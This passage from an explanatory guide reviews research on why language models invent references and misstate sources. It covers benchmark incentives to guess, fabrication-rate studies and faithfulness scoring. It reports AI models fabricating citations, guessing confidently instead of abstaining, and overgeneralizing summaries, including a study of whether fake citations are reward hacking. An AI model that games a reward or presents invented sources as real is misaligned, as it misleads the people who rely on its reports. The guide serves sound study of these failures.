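The theory doesn't explain why models invent references, the case academic writers most need explained. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, and the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent the rest. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model's parameters have to store much more than article titles.

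If capacity is the problem, models should make more errors on more obscure works, and they do. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites Niimi's finding that models' accuracy on a reference rises with the logarithm of its citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Citation count is a proxy for how often the training text repeats the reference.

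Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. The share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for heavily cited papers. The researchers conclude that the models rely on memory even when they can search. But memory can't explain why GPT-5's accuracy on papers about AI fell from 60% for those from 2025 to 35% for those from 2026, since its training knowledge ended in October 2024, before any of them appeared. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that drop to search engines, which had not yet indexed the newest papers properly. Asking about a recent paper is therefore risky because the model doesn't remember it and a search may not find it.

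Some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. The model that miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK received the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), so most of its letters were not separate in the input. A later model from the same developer spelled the word out first and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues also mention questions that resemble a familiar one but have a different answer, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model may answer the familiar question instead.

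### Why models guess when they could abstain

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements. The model could learn to say "I don't know" at this stage, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, and the rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

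Under right-or-wrong grading, any guess with a chance of success has a better expected score than an abstention. If two models know exactly the same things, the one that always guesses will rank higher. Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *c* can then expect

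*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points for answering. This is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 40% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
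| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

A guess made at 40% confidence earns 0.4 points on average under ordinary grading, but loses 1.4 points on average when the confidence threshold is 0.75. (The paper lists the penalty for a wrong answer at that threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.) A lawyer looking for a case to cite would set the threshold close to 1, since one invented case can do more harm than several missing ones.

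Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test will change little while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

This part of their argument has weaker support than the mathematics. The survey of benchmarks shows what developers have reason to aim for, but not how much this contributes to any assistant's hallucination. Finding out would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results. User preferences may also encourage guessing. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. A model trained on such preferences would learn to guess regardless of how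 benchmarks scored its answers.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers go further and argue that no language model can avoid hallucinating. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a technique called diagonalization. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. The proof is valid, but its "truth" is defined only to contradict the models, and nothing connects it to the world people write about.

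Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, raises further objections to a similar proof from 2024. That proof requires infinitely many inputs, whereas real prompts and answers have a limited length, and it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Xu also reports a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who argue that even if some errors are unavoidable across infinitely many inputs, good enough data and training can make the chance of encountering one as small as desired.

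Xu still believes that hallucination is inevitable, for a different reason. A useful model has to generalize beyond what it has seen. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, nobody wants it to answer "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. But the world changes and the model's experience is limited, so some of its generalizations will fail. This is a good argument that a useful model will sometimes be wrong, as people are, but it doesn't show that the model has to present a doubtful inference as settled fact.

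In the most troublesome result for assistants, Das and Srivastava (2026), writing in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could escape the earlier bound by giving up calibration. They show that, under their assumptions, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone won't prevent this. The crucial assumption is that, once the model has seen its training data, every statement it has not seen is equally likely to be true. This describes birthdays well, but not arithmetic or a careful inference from two known facts, where the training text does favour one unseen statement over another. They also define hallucination strictly, so a model trained on Wikipedia text hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it is true.

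Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, except for models fresh from pretraining. They describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it couldn't draft a report. Imamura gives a precise version of this trade-off between avoiding errors and answering questions for mathematics. No program that always finishes with a response can answer "yes" to every statement provable in a theory such as arithmetic and "no" to every statement refutable in it. Such a program can avoid all errors, but only by abstaining on some of these statements. (A program that searched for proofs would settle them all, but it would run forever on any statement that is neither provable nor refutable in the theory.) As Imamura says, the theorem provides no estimate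 of how often real systems hallucinate. It is even less relevant to whether a particular journal article exists, because a finite catalogue can settle that.

### What happens when a prompt asks for references

Assistants may invent references because training has rewarded them for it. This would be a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture. If the people or programs that rate answers prefer those with sources but don't look the sources up, an invented reference scores as well as a real one. Naboulsi (2026) set out to test this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and registered the predictions and methods before querying any model.

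The study uses 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third are requests for well-known works. Another third are requests for works that only 2 to 49 others have cited, which a model is unlikely to have memorized. The rest are unanswerable because the works do not exist. Naboulsi put the questions to checkpoints (saved versions) of the same openly available models at successive stages of training, from the end of pretraining to the finished release. Naboulsi planned to test 23 checkpoints, but ran 12 and later added three.

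On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% at the final stage. These are shares of all answers, including those without references, and a real title listed with another work's authors counts as fabricated. Most of the rise came at the first stage after pretraining, when developers train the model on example responses. Models fresh from pretraining rarely cite anything, so the low starting figure doesn't mean their references are reliable. For one of them, only 5% of answers contained a reference, compared with 76% for its finished version.

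Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions, where a real reference exists but the model probably can't recall it, but that did not happen. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with 12 checkpoints. Using 15 raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate was then slightly in the opposite direction.

Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate of models trained beyond pretraining rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced a rate 28 percentage points lower than asking for citations did, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Three of the four models that had only been pretrained fabricated less when asked for citations, mostly because they stopped citing. The fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more, and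 Naboulsi doesn't know why.

Naboulsi also trained a simple program to choose between answers by the surface features of their references, without checking whether the works existed. It picked the finished model's answer 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of references, that figure fell to 52%, so the program was mainly picking whichever answer had more. An evaluator that counts sources without opening them would therefore favour models that fabricate more.

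Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a model that has simply learned to follow instructions would also supply references on request, whether or not it had any. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could separate the two explanations. The planned tests of closed commercial models did not take place, and the search for internal signs of fabrication covered only a small model instead of the planned large one. The absolute rates are also rough, because a language model checked the references by searching the web. In a hand-checked sample, it caught 78% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged some real ones. The large differences between prompts are more reliable than any single percentage.

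Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in commercial products. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents, then checked the references automatically against bibliographic databases. The systems produced more invalid or inconsistent references when the prompts set stricter citation requirements. When the prompts set none, unsupported claims were the more frequent fault. Thirty-six documents from four systems are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but its direction agrees with Naboulsi's prompt experiment.

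The wording of a request therefore affects which fault a checker should look for first. "Explain the decline of the town's weaving trade, with ten peer-reviewed references" is a very risky prompt if historians have published only four articles on the subject, because an assistant can reach ten only by inventing some references or overstating the relevance of others. Removing the demand for references may reduce the number of fabricated ones, but the claims about the weavers would be no better grounded, and the checker would have no references to look up.

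## Estimating how often assistants invent references and facts

Published fabrication rates range from almost zero to 98%. The tests use different models and tasks and count different errors as fabrication, so a percentage means little without those details.

The most widely cited figures come from William H. Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then tried to find all 636 works cited. They counted 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's as fabricated (Naser, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 2026), meaning that they could not verify that the works existed (Meiklejohn, *Science at LLM Speed*). Many references to real works also contained substantial errors.

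Those percentages are out of date. In November 2026, Queen and Zou gave Walters and Wilder's prompts to newer models (*The shelf life of LLM findings*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever made up a reference, but some other models still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the best current models as "at or approaching zero" on this test.

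The test was one of 50 that Queen and Zou used to find out whether well-known claims about language models still hold. They class the claim about fabricated references as "expired", but newer models may still fabricate some. A claim expires when the trend across newer models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less, so a claim based on a 55% fabrication rate could expire while newer models still fabricate 11% of their references. A claim can also expire while the effect stays strong in some individual models, and an employer may have licensed one of those.

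### A biomedical test of 26 models

Two months earlier, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that more than half of all responses contained fabrication. They took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked every model for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The identifier could be a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication's web page. The models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, and none could search the web during the test.

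The researchers looked up each title in four bibliographic indexes and sorted 24,518 responses into four categories:

- **Verifiable** (30.9%): the title belongs to a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it.
- **Partial match** (12.0%): the title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it.
- **Fabricated** (55.4%): the title matches no paper in the indexes.
- **Declined** (1.7%): the model refused to supply a reference.

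A verifiable reference can still contain errors. Among these references, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. The models typically gave the right first author and invented the coauthors. One likely reason is that citations often shorten the author list to the first author and "et al.", so that name appears far more often in the training text than the coauthors' names.

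Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field checked. Another 28.0% named a real paper but had something wrong or missing, and most of these are corrupted references. They are easy to miss because someone who looks up the title and sees that the journal, year and first author match will probably not check the third coauthor. Identifiers can also be misleading. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

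Models that cite real papers about equally often can differ widely in how accurately they list the authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. Citation style may explain part of this gap. Lists correctly shortened with "et al." were accepted, so a model that stopped after one name had fewer chances to make a mistake than a model that listed six.

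The average of 55.4% describes this set of models, which includes very small ones. Mistral's Ministral 3B fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never produced a verifiable one. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses and got every field right in 31.8%. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of complete accuracy, at 54.6%.

These figures are also less precise than you might expect from 24,518 responses, because the models answered the same 69 passages repeatedly. If the responses were independent, the margin of error on the overall rate would be about 0.6 percentage points either way. Topaz and colleagues accounted for the repetition and got a range of 50.2% to 60.5%.

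### Choosing the denominator

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study, at 10.2% of all responses. It also declined to give a reference in 52.1% of responses, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Of the 47.9% in which it did give a reference, 21.3% (10.2/47.9) named a paper that did not exist.

Sonnet 4.5 declined in fewer than 3% of responses and fabricated references in 13.0%. Which of the two models looks better depends on the denominator used to calculate the fabrication rate.

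| Fabricated references as a share of | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Responses that gave a reference | 21.3% | About 13% |
| Responses that named no real paper | 16.4% | More than 81% |

The middle row is the relevant one for someone who already has a reference from the model. The bottom row, calculated from the study's figures, shows what each model did when it failed to name a real paper. Opus 4.8 usually declined, while Sonnet 4.5 nearly always made something up. A model can get a low figure in the top row by knowing the literature or by declining most requests, and a reader can't tell which from that figure alone.

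Whether the caution of Opus 4.8 is worth having depends on how much harm a fabricated reference does. Suppose that a real paper earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a fabricated reference costs *k* points, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Over 100 requests, Opus 4.8 would score 37.7 − 10.2*k*. Sonnet 4.5 would score roughly 85 − 13*k*. Opus 4.8 comes out ahead only if *k* is above about 17, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 94%. An author who looks up every reference anyway loses a minute or two on each fake, and would do better with Sonnet 4.5. A lawyer about to file a brief might well put the cost above 17. (The calculation is generous to Sonnet 4.5, since it gives full credit for a real paper with invented coauthors.)

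Rates also differ in what they measure. Walters and Wilder's 55% is the share of references that were fabricated, while Naboulsi's 56.7% for obscure questions is the share of answers with at least one fabricated reference, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. An answer or document with more references has more chances to contain a fabricated one. If each of 30 references in a document has an independent 1% chance of being fabricated, the chance of at least one fabrication is 26%. At 5% per reference, it is 79%. Real errors probably cluster in the obscure parts of a subject, which would leave more documents with no fabrications and the others with more.

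### What counts as a match

Naser's own audit, from March 2026, is larger than the biomedical study but harder to interpret. Ten models supplied 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI research, and a program looked for each one in three databases. Naser reports that between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references were hallucinated, depending on the model.

The program scored each reference out of 100 for how closely it matched the nearest database record. Title similarity made up 60% of the score, and agreement on authors and year made up 20% each. In the headline rates, every reference scoring below 80 counts as hallucinated. But when Naser had a language model with web search look up 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, the model classified 71 as real. References in this range make up 58% of all those counted as hallucinated in the audit.

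Naser also reports what happens if the cutoff is 65, and the rates fall for every model.

| Model | Rate with cutoff at 80 | Rate with cutoff at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
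| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All references together | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The check of 75 references suggests that the stricter rates are too high, although Naser calls them conservative. The right-hand column is the better estimate of how often these models cite works that do not exist. It may still be slightly high, since 8 of 75 references that the audit had classed as hallucinated also turned out to be real. The left-hand column is closer to the share of references that need some correction.

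The choice of cutoff also affects how much newer models appear to improve. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, the rate fell by 34 points on the strict count but by only 7 on the looser one. Changing the cutoff also moves Kimi K2.5 from sixth place to last. From Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, the rate rose on both counts, so newer models are not always more reliable. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found a similar reversal in legal drafting, where the newer GPT-5.1 did worse, with a rate of 6.57%.

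For someone without access to a database, the audit's most useful result is that repeated references are more likely to be real. Naser put each prompt to each model three times. References that turned up in only one of the three runs matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that turned up in two or three. Agreement between models had an even larger effect. By the strict count, 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced were real, against 95.6% of those that three or more produced. A model that has memorised a paper's title tends to produce the same title each time, while an invented title depends partly on chance and so varies. Some of the difference may be an artefact, though, because a model that garbles a real title also produces a string that no other model repeats. Repetition also favours famous works, so an author who kept only repeated references would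 lose many good obscure ones.

### Why the same model gets different rates

Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, appears in both studies. In Naser's audit, 51% of its references matched a real work on the strict count and 82% on the looser one. In the biomedical test, only 2.2% of its responses were verifiable. One reason for the difference is that Topaz and colleagues required an identifier, a string of digits and letters that a model has to reproduce exactly. The other is that their test gave the model less freedom. A model asked for influential work on a broad topic can name whichever papers it recalls best, but a model filling a gap in a particular sentence needs a paper on that sentence's point and may not recall one.

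Of the 69 passages, 50 had carried a fabricated reference in print, which Topaz and colleagues had found in an earlier audit of published papers. Nobody had shown that a real paper supported the statements in those passages, and there may not be one. The models hardly ever reproduced the published fake and generally invented a new one, so a list of known fabrications would not have caught the new fakes. Adjusting the results so that every model had the same mix of passages made little difference, but the adjusted mix still contained the same proportion of these passages. The prompts also asked explicitly for a complete reference. The study is therefore a good guide to what happens when an author writes a claim first and then tells an assistant to find a citation for it. The fabrication rate would probably be lower for an open request such as "What should I read on this?"

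The biomedical rates come from models working from memory through the developers' programming interfaces. Many people use the same models in chat applications that can search the web, where the model can copy a record it has found. Topaz and colleagues say that results may differ for such systems. A low rate with search on also doesn't show that the same model is safe with search off, or that it will search every time it should.

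The rate varies considerably by subject. On Naser's strict count it was 26.6% for AI research, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate science and 50.1% for structural engineering, whose journals are mostly behind paywalls. It can also vary within a field. Naser cites a study of GPT-4o by Linardon and colleagues, in which 6% of references on major depressive disorder were fabricated, compared with 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. All ten models in Naser's audit also did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models recall frequently cited works better.

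Larger models did better in both studies. Among the biomedical responses, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave verifiable references 34.6% of the time and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.1%. Naser tested mostly small, cheap models, including two "minis", a "nano" and two Haikus, so the audit is weak evidence of how a company's best model would perform. Its results should still concern anyone whose application switches to a smaller model without notice when demand is high or a free allowance runs out.

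Published tests also often cover old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 *PLOS One* article, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. The AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Results can also go out of date quickly after publication. Queen and Zou found that most of their 50 claims had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months.

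The biomedical study and the rerun of Walters and Wilder's prompts probably got different results partly because they tested models of different ages. The newest model that Topaz and colleagues tested dates from May 2026, while Queen and Zou included models released as late as September. The tasks also differ, because a model can choose its own references when writing a short literature review but not when filling a gap in a biomedical passage. The two results are compatible, and an author should rely on the one whose task is closer to their own. Nobody has shown that the latest models would do as well at filling those 69 gaps as they did at writing the reviews.

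### Short factual questions

Invented facts are harder to count than invented references, because a paragraph has no list of claims to look up. Researchers therefore often use questions with one short answer, such as a date or the name of a university. They mark each response as right, wrong or an abstention, and can calculate the error rate over all questions or only over those answered. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only 50 of them and gets 45 right. The first model ranks higher by correct answers, but it gives 40 false answers and the second gives 5. A benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't show this difference, so readers need at least two of the three counts.

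The choice of questions can bring the measured hallucination rate down to zero. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on Monperrus's own biography, a subject on which the examiner could recognize any mistake. Several models did not hallucinate at all, including the GPT-5 family, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet GPT-5-mini had a rate of at least 9.3% in Naser's audit, and Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of the time on the biomedical passages. A model can avoid inventing anything in a biography if it knows the person's career or admits that it doesn't, but neither would show that it can recall an obscure paper's title, authors and DOI.

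For models of late 2026, the broadest evidence on invented facts again comes from Queen and Zou, whose trends run to September 30. Several familiar failures have expired, including miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long document and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Hallucination in niche subjects has only weakened, meaning more than a fifth of the original effect remains. The same is true of invented software packages, where a model writes code that depends on a package nobody has published. A near-zero rate of invented references in a general literature review is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will give the right dates for an obscure town councillor.

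## Judging whether text matches the sources it was given or cites

An assistant may cite real works, with every detail of the references correct, and still attribute claims to them that they do not contain. Searching a catalogue for the title reveals a fabricated reference, but to find a misattributed claim, a reader has to open the source and compare it with the assistant's sentence. A summary of an uploaded document needs the same comparison, even if the summary contains no references.

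### Ways to misstate a real source

Take a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Its authors concluded that a weekly dose controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index (BMI). If that conclusion is the source, a sentence citing it could go wrong in at least five ways:

- **Contradiction:** "Dulaglutide also lowered patients' BMI." The authors found no effect on BMI.
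- **Unsupported addition:** "Patients preferred the weekly dose to daily tablets." This may be true, but the conclusion contains nothing about preferences.
- **Overgeneralization:** "Dulaglutide controls blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes." The trial tested only young people.
- **Wrong attribution:** "The World Health Organization found that dulaglutide works better than a placebo." The finding is real, but somebody else made it.
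- **Lost qualification:** "Dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo." Without the 26 weeks, a reader may assume that the effect lasts.

Ji and colleagues' 2022 survey would class a contradiction of the source as intrinsic hallucination and an addition to it as extrinsic. Overgeneralizations, wrong attributions and omitted qualifications are harder to spot because most of the sentence matches the source.

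One sentence can also contain several faults. The dulaglutide example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), in which Meta's Llama 3.3 summarized the trial. Llama called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. That summary omits the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and it adds a claim about safety that is not in the trial authors' conclusion.

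### Scoring a text claim by claim

To measure faithfulness, researchers split a text into claims small enough to check separately. They look for each claim in the source, then report the share that the source supports. Suppose a user uploads this invented note:

> In spring 2024 the town library surveyed 212 adult members by post. Of these, 61% said they had read more since the library began lending e-books, and 12% said they had read less. Members estimated their own reading, so the figures may be too high. In an earlier survey, the county council found that cost was the most common reason for not buying books.

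The assistant summarizes it as follows:

> In 2024 the library surveyed 212 members by post. E-books make people read more. After the library began lending e-books, 61% of members read more and 21% read less. Older members gained the most. The library also found that cost was the most common reason for not buying books.

The summary contains about eight claims.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
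| 1. The library surveyed 212 members | Yes | |
| 2. It surveyed them by post | Yes | |
| 3. It did so in 2024 | Yes | |
| 4. E-books make people read more | Partly | Overgeneralization: the note covers members of one library and does not show that e-books caused the change |
| 5. 61% of members read more | Partly | Lost qualification: they said so, and the figure may be too high |
| 6. 21% read less | No | Contradiction: the note gives 12% |
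| 7. Older members gained the most | No | Unsupported addition |
| 8. The library found that cost was the commonest reason | Partly | Wrong attribution: the county council found it |

Suppose a summary makes eight claims, and its sources fully support three and partly support another three. The summary scores 37.5% if only full support counts, about 56% if partly supported claims earn half a point, and 75% if they earn a full point. Because the same summary can look mostly wrong or mostly right, a published faithfulness score means little without the rule for partial support.

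The score also depends on how a checker splits the text into claims. Claims 1 to 3 come from one short sentence, and another checker might count them as a single claim. That would leave six claims and lower the strict score from 37.5% to 17% without any change in the summary.

The score also gives every claim the same weight, even though somebody might quote claim 4 in a funding application and hardly anyone will use the detail in claim 2. It ignores omissions too. The first sentence of the summary would score 100% on its own, although it leaves out everything the survey found.

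Researchers often have another language model do the splitting and checking because doing it by hand is slow. The checking model can also make mistakes, as Naboulsi's did with references. An automatic score is more believable if people have checked some of the results.

### How often people misquote their sources

Researchers were checking by hand whether medical articles matched the works they cited long before language models existed. They call any statement credited to a source a quotation, whether or not it repeats the source's words. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 of these studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% contained a major one.

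A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In one early example, authors claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources they cited did not mention the syndrome. A minor error does not affect the main point. One article referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a claim-by-claim score, the major error would earn no credit, while the minor one would probably earn partial credit.

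The same two researchers later updated the estimate in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. The total error rate was 16.9%, and the rate of major errors was 8.0%. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT.

The drop from 25.4% to 16.9% comes mostly from changing the denominator from references to quotations. Many of the studies gave only the number of references checked, and authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. If an article cites 100 references 156 times and makes 25 errors, it has 25 errors per 100 references, but only 16% of its quotations are wrong. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original 28 studies, the old estimate fell to 17.0%. They found no improvement over time. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in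 medical research articles* corrects the same mistake in earlier reviews and puts the error rate at 14.5% for original research articles.

These are averages over very different studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Checkers also disagree with each other. Their agreement averaged 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement may be better on major errors than on minor ones, which suggests that partial support is hardest to judge by hand as well.

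An assistant can also repeat human misquotations. If a search returns a medical article that describes an earlier trial, the assistant may repeat the description and cite the trial without anyone checking the trial report. By the 2025 estimate, about one in 12 such descriptions is seriously wrong. When the description is wrong, the assistant's sentence matches the article it retrieved but misrepresents the trial it cites.

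### Summaries that overstate research

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether summaries by ten language models go beyond what the original authors claimed. They collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and full articles from journals such as *Science* and *The Lancet*, and looked for three kinds of change.

Text can depart from its source by turning a result about particular participants into a claim about a whole category. In a study of patients having hip or knee replacements, those given aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those given another drug, enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations.

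Changing the past tense to the present can also make a claim broader than its source. A paper on a coffee trial reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which extends the result beyond the people in the trial.

The third is a change from description to advice. One study stated that its findings had implications for government communicators and made more research possible on how information is presented, but Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

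In March 2025, the researchers had the newer models in the test summarize 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion where the abstract had none. The researchers tried some models with three prompts: a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
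|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies made three of the four models worse, and DeepSeek's rate more than doubled. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but have not tested, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They tried only one wording, so the result doesn't show that other requests for care would also backfire.

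The researchers also compared the models' summaries with those of human experts, using 100 medical articles that specialists had summarized for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. The gap might be smaller for summaries by press officers and marketing departments, who have more reason to exaggerate.

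The percentages include many small departures from the sources, so they are not rates of seriously misleading summaries. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as much as declaring a drug safe. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the original authors had made the broader claims, not whether those claims were justified. That is a sensible test for a summary, because the reader wants to know what the original authors concluded.

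Some of the study's own numbers also need careful reading. The paper describes Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but 39 is a ratio of odds, which grows much faster than a ratio of percentages when the percentages are high. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and in 89 of the summaries Llama wrote with the plain request, about four and a half times as many.

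The study's models are now out of date, and so is its advice to use Claude or an older model, which was based on how particular versions performed in early 2025. Like most of the claims that Queen and Zou retested, the study's main finding may have weakened or disappeared since. Its list of changes remains useful because someone checking a summary can look for them whichever model wrote it. The temperature finding may also help people who can adjust that setting, since the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

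### Answers that cite web pages and court cases

An assistant that searches has to find the source as well as describe it. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. In 1,600 queries, they gave every excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

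The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. Some tools made up links, and some cited copies of an article on other websites. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee that the company's tool would cite the publisher accurately.

The Tow Center tested attribution, or whether a tool could name the source of a passage. A tool could pass that test and still misreport what the article says. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a separate test of news summaries that comes closer to measuring such misreporting. It found misrepresentations in 15% of summaries from OpenAI's GPT models, 17% from Perplexity, 27% from Microsoft's Copilot and 34% from Google's Gemini. The makers have since replaced or revised the products in both tests, so the results don't show which tool to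 choose now.

Legal research companies made a stronger promise about their assistants, which retrieve cases from the companies' own databases. They marketed retrieval as "eliminating" hallucinations or offered "hallucination-free" legal citations. In a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

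A promise about citations can also guarantee less than it seems to, because an assistant can link to a real case and still misstate what the judge held.

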